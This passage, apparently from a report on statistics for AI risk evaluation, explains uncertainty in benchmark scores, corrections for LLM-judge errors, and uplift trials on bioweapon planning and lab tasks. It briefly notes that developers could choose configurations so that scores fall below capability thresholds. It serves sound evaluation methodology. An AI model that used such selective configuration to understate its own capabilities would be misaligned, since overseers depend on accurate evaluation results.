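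How much of the variance comes from repeated runs and how much from the choice of questions depends on the task. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' performance on the table problems varied less from run to run but more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore gain more from repeated runs on the logic questions and more from new questions on the tables.

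The measurand determines whether the variance between questions counts toward the uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report behind that comparison, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, so its uncertainty comes only from randomness in the answers. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

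A capability threshold concerns what people could do with a model outside the test, so the evaluator needs to use generalized accuracy, with its larger uncertainty. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

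### Prompts, settings and total evaluation error

The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, in opposite directions on different types of task. On one engineering benchmark, removing a model's tools cut its score from 74% to 38%. Tool access belongs in the definition of the measurand, because the evaluator can decide which tools a real attacker would have. But no threshold depends on the exact wording of a prompt, so the effect of wording on the score is a source of uncertainty.

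An attacker would presumably keep whichever prompt worked best, so an evaluator may want to measure the model's best performance instead of its average. Reporting the highest score from several prompts tends to overstate that performance. If five prompts were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.035, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high on average. The International Network recommends choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. It suggests starting with 20% to 30% of the questions reserved for the final score, but adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage. With 200 questions, this leaves 40 to 60 for the final score and roughly doubles the standard uncertainty of a 46% score, to between 0.064 and 0.079.

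Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, brings these sources together as "total evaluation error". With $n$ questions, $V$ prompts and $M$ judges, and leaving out the terms for interactions, the variance of a score is roughly

$$u^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompts}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judges}}^2}{M}.$$

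The usual standard error includes only the first term. In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the full standard error, so the full standard error was about two to three times what an evaluator would have reported.

Messing showed the consequences on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. Three judge models scored every match under five versions of the prompt, giving 15 configurations. Messing treated the average over all 15 as the true value and counted how often a 95% confidence interval from a single configuration contained it. The share was reasonably close to 95% with samples of 100 matches, but only 78% with samples of 2,000.

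With more matches, the intervals contained the true value less often because they narrowed around each configuration's own long-run average, which can differ from the true value. A rough calculation reproduces this pattern. If the long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 points around the true value, an ordinary interval contains the true value 94% of the time with 100 matches and 78% with 2,000. With 20,000 matches, it would do so only 37% of the time.

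Messing's "true value" is an average of machine verdicts. If all three judges favoured long answers, averaging would not remove that bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, notes that analysing how much scores vary cannot reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But averaging did bring the verdicts closer to the human votes, raising agreement on matches with a clear winner from 67.0% with a single judge to 72.5%.

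Published intervals can be even narrower than the ordinary ones, because some count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI's system cards use such a method, which the company says "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, uses a similar one. Its published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software through which a model acts), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The harness effect alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as large as the sampling error of a 46% score on 200 questions.

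| Source of uncertainty | Do more questions reduce it? | What else reduces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes, if they are not closely related to the old ones | Little |
| Randomness in the answers | Yes | More runs of each question |
| Prompt or harness | No | More prompts or harnesses |
| Choice of judge | No | More judges |
| Estimates of the judge's error rates | No | More human labels |

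To find out which source dominates, Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies all of them, then calculating how much each possible design change would help. In every application with a judge, using several judges reduced the projected variance more than any other single change. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, spending the same budget according to these calculations roughly halved the error. The International Network also recommends running several trials per question and calculating in advance how many questions the comparison needs. Much of its advice builds on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

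A developer who can choose the configuration can also manipulate the score. Messing estimates that a developer who submitted 27 variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and published only the best could gain 56 rating points if one judge and one prompt decided the matches, and 32 points if the site averaged over several. Developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena, but a developer who hopes to stay below a capability threshold could pick the judge or prompt that gives the lowest score.

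### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of correct answers it marks as correct, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong. (This "sensitivity" is unrelated to the sensitivity coefficients in the law of propagation.) An evaluator can estimate both by having human experts grade some of the answers the judge has graded.

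Let $p$ be the true score and $q$ the share of answers that the judge marks as correct. Then $q$ consists of the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts:

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

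In the invented example, experts have labelled 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The judge accepts 90 of the correct answers and rejects 85 of the wrong ones, so $Se = 0.90$ and $Sp = 0.85$. A model that got everything wrong would still score 15% with this judge. The judge overstates any true score below 60% and understates any above it. It marks 46% of the new model's 200 answers as correct, so the corrected score is (0.46 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.31/0.75 = 0.413.

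To propagate the uncertainty, write $D = Se + Sp - 1$ for the denominator and differentiate with respect to each input:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial Se} = -\frac{p}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial Sp} = \frac{1-p}{D}.$$

The first of these three sensitivity coefficients is always greater than 1 for an imperfect judge that does better than chance, so the correction magnifies the sampling error of the judge's score. The other two show that mistakes about correct answers matter most when the true score is high, and mistakes about wrong answers matter most when the true score is low. The binomial formula gives the standard uncertainty of each input. Combining these uncertainties with the coefficients gives an uncertainty budget, a table of how much each input contributes to the variance.

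| Input (all invented) | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$, from 200 tasks | 0.46 | 0.035 | 1.33 | 0.047 | 68% |
| $Se$, from 100 labels | 0.90 | 0.030 | −0.55 | −0.017 | 8% |
| $Sp$, from 100 labels | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.78 | 0.028 | 24% |

Adding the contributions in quadrature gives a standard uncertainty of 0.057, or 14% of 0.413. The earlier model's score of 30% on 2,000 tasks has a relative uncertainty of 3.4%, so the relative uncertainty of $S$ is also about 14%. This figure excludes uncertainty from the prompt and the harness. A harness effect as large as the one on Terminal-Bench would raise it to about 18%.

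Lee and colleagues derive the same variance and test intervals based on it in simulations where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few particular scores. Their version adjusts for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In the invented example, this barely changes the 95% interval, which runs from 0.30 to 0.52 with the adjustment and from 0.30 to 0.53 without it.

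### How much human labelling a judge can save

Sampling error in $q$ causes two thirds of the variance in the invented example, so giving the judge more tasks to grade would reduce the uncertainty. With the same human labels, even unlimited tasks would reduce the standard uncertainty only from 0.057 to 0.032, about 8% of the estimate. Halving the remaining uncertainty would take four times as many labels.

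If the experts had instead graded the new model's 200 answers themselves, their score would have had a standard uncertainty of 0.035, or 8.4%. The developer would therefore have been much better off without the judge. Even with unlimited tasks, the judge's score would have been only slightly more precise than the experts' score. This comparison also favors the judge, because experts labeling this model's answers at random would need about 240 labels to find 100 correct answers.

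Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge with unlimited tasks beats the same number of human grades. By their formula, when a model's true score is close to 50%, a judge that recognises correct and wrong answers equally well must get at least 85% of each right just to match the human grades. When the true score is 5%, it must get about 96% right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was good enough on an easier benchmark.

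Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests for judges, makes better use of the labels. It takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on the labelled answers. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones poorly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method of this general kind can be more precise than PPI++. With PPI++, each human label is worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

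Dorner and colleagues also prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments on MMLU and on a test of chat responses, they rarely saw larger reductions, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. This limit is a serious obstacle for testing a new frontier model, because the available judges may well be weaker than the model. It matters less where grading is much easier than doing the task, for instance because experts have written a detailed marking scheme.

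The theorem doesn't apply to the invented example, because the judge agrees with the experts on 87% of answers while the model is right on only 41% of tasks. Even so, the formula gives a factor of only 2.2. A judge with 87% agreement can also still be biased, with an average score up to 13 points too high or too low.

### When corrected scores break down

The correction works only if $Se$ and $Sp$ are right for the answers being judged. An error in either one shifts the corrected score in proportion to $1/D$. This factor is modest for the invented judge, with $D = 0.75$, but several times larger for a poor judge, and the correction fails as $D$ approaches zero.

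Reusing old labels saves money, but it can bias the corrected scores if a judge's error rates differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on questions with known answers. Two judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, in mathematics and biology. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the scores corrected with shared labels put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, $D$ was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other.

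Fiedler recommends reporting $D$ for each model, with a confidence interval, and the difference in $D$ between models. In biology these figures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics they looked acceptable, but the scores corrected with shared labels put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind even though the two models were practically equal. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, did better. It got the mathematics comparison nearly right and the direction right in biology, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 9 points, and most of its intervals did not contain the true difference.

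The invented developer could run into the same problem by estimating $Se$ and $Sp$ from the earlier model's answers. Suppose the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects only 75% of them instead of 85%. The true score would then be 0.21/0.65 = 0.32, not 0.41. This difference is larger than the standard uncertainty of 0.057, and the developer could not detect it from the uncertainty budget.

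Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Labelling a random sample of the new model's own test answers avoids both the bias from a different share of correct answers and the bias from changed error rates. It does not help if the experts are unreliable, because both methods treat the human label as the truth. This is a considerable assumption on open-ended biological or cyber tasks, where experts may disagree.

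### The case for leaving scores uncorrected

Correcting the judge's raw score removes bias but adds variance, so the raw score is sometimes the better one to report. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. In the invented example, the two scores are about equally accurate. The raw score of 0.46 has a standard uncertainty of 0.035 and is 0.047 too high if the corrected one is right. Together these make a typical error of 0.058, against 0.057 for the corrected score. With 50 labels of each kind instead of 100, the corrected score would have a typical error of 0.066, making it worse than the raw score.

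Evaluators who only want to rank models may not need the correction. If a judge does better than chance and makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model, a better model will still get a higher raw score. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under these conditions, right-or-wrong grading recovers the true ranking without human labels. This grading does not recover the true scores, and with three or more grades even the ranking can be impossible to recover.

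A threshold decision, however, needs more than a ranking. It also needs an uncertainty that reflects the score's actual error. An evaluator who reports 0.46 with a standard uncertainty of 0.035 leaves out the larger part of the typical error, which is the score's upward bias of 0.047. Grading more tasks makes this worse, because the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero while the bias stays the same. Correcting the score therefore seems right for a chain of estimates, even when it gains little accuracy, provided that the evaluator has enough labels to estimate the judge's error rates for that model.

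The bias also does not cancel when the developer divides one raw score by another. If the invented judge had graded the earlier model too, it would have turned a true score of 30% into 37.5%. The ratio of the raw scores would then be 0.46/0.375 = 1.23 instead of 1.38, and the estimated uplift ratio would fall from 1.99 to 1.77, further below the threshold of 3.

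## The uncertainty of uplift trials and expert estimates

Besides the benchmark ratio $S$, the invented developer's formula uses the uplift ratio $U$ from the trial and a factor $t$ that adjusts the trial result for real conditions. Trials are expensive, so most have few participants. Hardly anyone has measured a factor like $t$, so experts have to estimate it. Both $U$ and $t$ are therefore likely to be less certain than a benchmark score.

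### The uncertainty of an uplift ratio

An uplift trial resembles a drug trial. Researchers divide people into two groups, ideally at random, and give everyone the same task, but only one group may use the AI model. Anthropic lets the other group, called the control group, use only the internet, because it wants to know what the model adds beyond the most easily accessible alternative.

Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores with and without the model, $s_1$ and $s_0$ the standard deviations of individual scores, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of people. The uplift ratio is $U = m_1/m_0$. Each average has a standard uncertainty of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and relative variances add in a ratio, so

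$$\left[\frac{u(U)}{U}\right]^2 = \frac{1}{n_1}\left(\frac{s_1}{m_1}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n_0}\left(\frac{s_0}{m_0}\right)^2.$$

If the groups have the same size and spread, the control group contributes $U^2$ times as much variance as the other group, because its average is $U$ times smaller. At an uplift ratio of 3, the control group contributes 90% of the variance.

Other trials count successes. If $x_1$ people succeed with the model and $x_0$ without it, the binomial formula gives each success rate $p = x/n$ a relative variance of $(1-p)/x$. The ratio of the two rates then has

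$$\left[\frac{u(U)}{U}\right]^2 = \frac{1-p_1}{x_1} + \frac{1-p_0}{x_0}.$$

When success is rare, this is roughly $1/x_1 + 1/x_0$, so the precision depends on how many people succeed and hardly at all on how many take part. Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with a model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The ratio is 3, with a relative uncertainty of √(0.047 + 0.180), or 48%, and the control group contributes 79% of the variance. One more success in the control group would lower the ratio from 3 to 2.5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

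### Anthropic's trials

Few developers have published such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covered.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, people using Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had concluded that risk would remain acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

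Anthropic reports these scores without saying beside them what "±" means. With nine people in each group, the possible meanings give very different uncertainties:

| If "±" is | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 2.53, uncertainty 0.5 (19%) | 1.70, uncertainty 0.3 (19%) |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval for the average | 2.53, uncertainty 0.7 (29%) | 1.70, uncertainty 0.5 (30%) |
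| The standard error of the average | 2.53, uncertainty 1.4 (56%) | 1.70, uncertainty 1.0 (58%) |

The last reading is implausible. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39 points. Scores that average 25% can have a standard deviation of at most about 43 points, and only if everyone scores either 0% or 100%. Anthropic reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so scores near 100% seem unlikely. The relative uncertainty of each ratio is therefore probably between 19% and 30%.

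On any of the three readings, the limit of 2.8 is within one standard uncertainty of the Opus 4 result, so Anthropic was right to conclude that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It also concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them, but how well the trial supports this depends on what the unlabelled "±" means. The support is strong if "±" is a standard deviation, since 2.8 is then more than three standard uncertainties above the Sonnet 4 result of 1.70, but weak if it is a standard error, since the gap is then only 1.1 standard uncertainties.

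The upper threshold of 5 was out of reach, because even perfect scores would have given a ratio of only 4.

A rubric score also has no natural zero. Suppose 10 of the 100 points had been for things everyone got right. Without those points, the averages for Opus 4 and the control group would be 53 and 15, and the ratio would be 3.5 instead of 2.5 with the same plans. Counting complete successes would avoid this problem, but if a single critical failure makes a plan fail, nobody in any group succeeded, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

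For Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic describes a different trial, in which PhD-level experts wrote a virology protocol, and reports uplift ratios of 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4. Opus 4 has two published ratios, 2.53 and 1.82, because the two trials used different tasks and participants. Anterola and colleagues list the 1.82 beside Anthropic's failure to rule out its threshold for known weapons, but the ratio that contributed to that decision was 2.53. They also describe 1.82 and 1.97 as small-sample estimates without confidence intervals. Indeed, the text of the card gives average scores but no spread.

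The missing interval matters because Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. People using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, so the control group must have averaged about 0.339. If it had averaged 0.334, half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have been 2.

An outsider can estimate the uncertainty roughly. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, as they may have had in the earlier trial, the ratio of 1.97 has a standard uncertainty of about 0.26. If the errors are also roughly normal, there would be about a 45% chance that the true ratio is above 2. With the same standard deviation and ten people per group, the Opus 4 ratio of 1.82 has a standard uncertainty of about 0.31. The two trials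 therefore can't show whether Opus 4.5 helps experts more than Opus 4 does.

The trials also gave people different amounts of time, four days for Opus 4.5 and two for Opus 4, so Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control group's average would have given a ratio of 2.44 and wrongly attributed the effect of the two extra days to the model.

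Anthropic's 2026 cards rely on other measures:

| Model | People with the model | People without it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 | 8–10 | Uplift ratio of 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | Uplift ratio of 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5, chemistry trial | 7 | 3 | Expert ratings |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set an absolute benchmark of fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average. This removes the control group, the main source of uncertainty, from the calculation. But the benchmark measures how well people do with the model, whereas Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about how much the model helps them. To estimate the model's effect, an evaluator would again need the control group, which had only six people.

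The chemistry trial in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 had a control group of three. A standard deviation calculated from three observations is uncertain by about 50%, so an evaluator could hardly estimate the uncertainty of a ratio from this trial.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relies partly on experts who rate uplift from 0 to 4 after working with the model. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. The average of these ratings is 2, with a standard uncertainty of 1.0, a quarter of the whole scale. The ratings also only rank uplift, so a 2 doesn't mean twice as much uplift as a 1, and an evaluator cannot use the rating as $U$ in a product.

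### A trial with laboratory novices

A written plan is still far from a laboratory result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of practical work. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

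The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The formula for two success rates gives a relative uncertainty of 65%. The group with AI contributes slightly more of the variance because it had fewer successes. (A symmetric 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 1.8, but a ratio of success rates can't be negative, which is a sign that such ratios have skewed distributions.) In the same trial, with the same participants, 53 people succeeded at one of the individual tasks with AI and 42 without it. That ratio is 1.25, and its relative uncertainty is 13%, about a fifth as large, because more people succeeded.

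The researchers found no significant difference in the main outcome, but the trial could easily have missed one. They calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the effect includes a large reduction in success and an uplift of two and a half times.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together to get more out of the data. It estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These intervals correspond to relative uncertainties of just over 30%, half that of the raw ratio. The improvement depends on the assumption that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. Recording partial progress also provided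 more information. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with AI.

The trial probably understates what newer models and more practised users could do. Participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

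### From trial results to real effects

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It considered text-based trials weak proxies for real scenarios, which also require hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. To be conservative, it nevertheless applied a similar threshold to the trial. In the notation of the invented example, this amounts to setting $t$ at about 1 with no uncertainty. The choice is cautious only if real conditions reduce the uplift ratio.

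Dividing the laboratory trial's 1.42 for a typical task by the planning trial's 2.53 for Opus 4 gives a crude estimate of 0.56 for $t$. Its relative uncertainty is about 37%, even if "±" in the planning trial was a standard deviation. The estimate is crude because the trials had different tasks, participants and models, but it suggests that setting $t$ at 1 was cautious in this case. A proper measurement of $t$ from two trials of this size would be about as imprecise.

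Most threats lack even that much data, so evaluators ask experts. The most detailed public attempt is by SaferAI, the research organisation whose ransomware probabilities Anterola and colleagues borrowed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyber risk in nine attack scenarios. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers built up the probability from the steps of the attack, which they took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

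They first estimated each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, using threat reports and past cases, and had one specialist review each model. To estimate how the factors would change with an AI model of a given ability, they measured ability by scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then gave a second round of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way of collecting expert judgements.

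Because repeating the exercise for all nine scenarios would have taken a lot of expert time, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They then fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For each expert, the simulation draws values for all the factors from that expert's distributions and calculates the total risk. Pooling the draws gives a distribution that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

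In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was higher still for a system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios.

That last finding concerns the size of the increase, and a factor that causes little of the increase can still cause much of the uncertainty. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. One reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold. The quantities still may not be the largest items in an uncertainty budget, because the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of many steps. Five independent steps with a relative uncertainty of 20% each give a combined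 relative uncertainty of 45%.

The estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. This is a problem for evaluators, because the harder tasks are the ones that matter for new frontier models, and experts have the least experience with what these models can do.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and so was their estimate of total risk. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI. An evaluator who replaced the human experts with simulated ones would therefore get a narrower uncertainty range without any new evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

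### Turning an expert's interval into a standard uncertainty

The conversion for a 95% interval also works for a 90% interval, with 1.645 in place of 1.96. If the interval runs from $a$ to $b$ and the expert's uncertainty is roughly normal, the standard uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{b - a}{2 \times 1.645}.$$

Experts often think about quantities such as damage in multiples ("it could be three times higher or three times lower"), and then it makes more sense to work with logarithms:

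$$u(\ln x) = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{2 \times 1.645}.$$

The choice of formula can matter. Anterola and colleagues based their estimate of cyber harm on a baseline of USD 500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. The first formula gives a standard uncertainty of USD 274 billion, or 55% of the baseline. The second gives 0.70, or roughly 70%. All of their dollar figures are proportional to the baseline, so this input alone gives each a relative uncertainty of at least 55%.

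The central estimate also needs care. In their earlier paper on methods, Murray and colleagues ask experts for an interval and a mode, the single most likely value, but the law of propagation requires the mean. The mean and mode are equal for a symmetric distribution, but if the expert's uncertainty is normal on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ times the mode. It is only 6% larger when $\sigma$ is 0.2, but about twice as large when $\sigma$ is 0.7. With $\sigma$ at 0.7, an evaluator who put the mode into a product would get an estimate about half as large as it should be.

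Several experts will give several answers. If $m$ experts have standard uncertainties $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ and their central estimates have variance $s^2$ around the average, pooling their distributions gives

$$u^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i^2 + s^2.$$

Suppose nine experts each have a relative uncertainty of 20%, and their central estimates have a standard deviation of 30%. The pooled uncertainty is √(0.04 + 0.09), or 36%. Treating the nine answers as repeated observations would instead give 30%/√9, or 10%, which would be right if the experts' errors were independent. But experts who have all read the same few trials are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so 36% is the safer estimate.

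A few extreme answers can decide the outcome of a survey. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff how much the model improved their productivity. The median improvement was 100%, which doubles output, and the mean was 220%, which multiplies it by 3.2. Anthropic had set its limit at a threefold boost and applied it to the median, so the model was below the limit even though the mean was above it.

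### Are experts' intervals too narrow?

All these conversions assume that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If the expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, the divisor should be $2 \times 0.84$ instead of $2 \times 1.645$. The standard uncertainty would nearly double, and that input's contribution to the variance would nearly quadruple.

The laboratory trial provides some evidence about how well experts forecast uplift. Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Chance could explain the gap in the control group, where the forecast implied about nine successes and there were five. But in the group with AI, the forecast implied 21 successes and there were four. Even the upper end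 of a 95% interval around that group's observed rate is about 13%, less than half the forecast. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments.

This evidence covers only one trial, and the published forecasts are single numbers, so it doesn't show how often the experts' intervals would have missed. The experts were clearly wrong about how many people with AI would succeed, but they may not have been wrong about the uplift ratio, because their forecast of 27/12, or 2.25, is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. In SaferAI's study, experts differed greatly in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty.

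Evaluators can measure and correct for overconfidence by asking each expert questions with known answers, counting how often the expert's intervals contain the truth, and widening later intervals to match. This is feasible in cybersecurity, where decades of incident data supply such questions. Anterola and colleagues point out, however, that nobody can check estimates about biological weapons against real attacks, because there have been almost none. Uplift trials offer a partial substitute. If experts gave an interval for each trial's result before the trial ended, evaluators would gradually learn how much to widen the intervals, at least for questions of that type.

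Others rely on better procedures, such as calibration training and structured discussion of disagreements, both of which Anterola and colleagues recommend. Discussion can correct misunderstandings and supply facts that some experts lacked. But it can also lead experts to agree without becoming more accurate, which would shrink $s$ in the formula above and make the pooled uncertainty too small. Evaluators should therefore keep the first-round estimates and report the spread both before and after discussion.

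The best argument for using experts' intervals is that an evaluator who ignores the step from trial to reality in effect sets $t$ at exactly 1, which is a stronger claim than any expert would make. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. These arguments justify including an expert's interval in the calculation, but they don't show that it is wide enough. Until there is better evidence on calibration, an evaluator can calculate the result twice, once with the experts' uncertainties as stated and once with them doubled, and see whether the decision changes.

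## Errors that more runs do not reduce and errors that stages share

Some errors shift an estimate in the same direction every time, whereas doubling an expert's interval only makes the result less certain. If a test gives a model too little time, a thousand more runs under the same limit will leave the score too low by the same amount. An error can also affect several stages at once, as when one judge grades all of them. The law of propagation can account for both kinds of error, but only if the evaluator includes them in the formula.

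### Correcting for a known effect

JCGM calls an influence that shifts results consistently a systematic effect. Its example is a voltmeter that disturbs the circuit it measures and so gives a slightly wrong voltage. A technician calculates the shift from the electrical properties of the voltmeter and the circuit, then corrects the reading. The technician knows those properties only approximately, so the correction has its own standard uncertainty, which also enters the formula.

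Except in very special circumstances, JCGM advises against leaving a result uncorrected and reporting a larger uncertainty instead. The estimate would stay wrong, and anyone who used it in a later calculation would carry the error forward.

Suppose an evaluator averages $n$ observations to get $\bar q$, then corrects the average with a scale factor $\beta$ and an offset $\alpha$, so that the corrected result is $w = \alpha + \beta\bar q$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of single observations, the law of propagation gives

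$$u^2(w) = u^2(\alpha) + \bar q^2\,u^2(\beta) + \frac{\beta^2 s^2}{n}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 50% on 200 questions. The evaluators think that better tools and prompts would have raised the score by between 0 and 20% of its value, with all values in that range equally likely. The midpoint is 10%, so the correction factor $\beta$ is 1.10 and the corrected score is 55%. The standard uncertainty of $\beta$ is $0.10/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.058, which gives the corrected score a standard uncertainty of 4.8 percentage points. This falls to 3.1 points with 2,000 questions and 2.9 with 20,000. Adding more questions would barely reduce it further, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from $\beta$. Reducing that requires a better estimate of how much the score would have risen.

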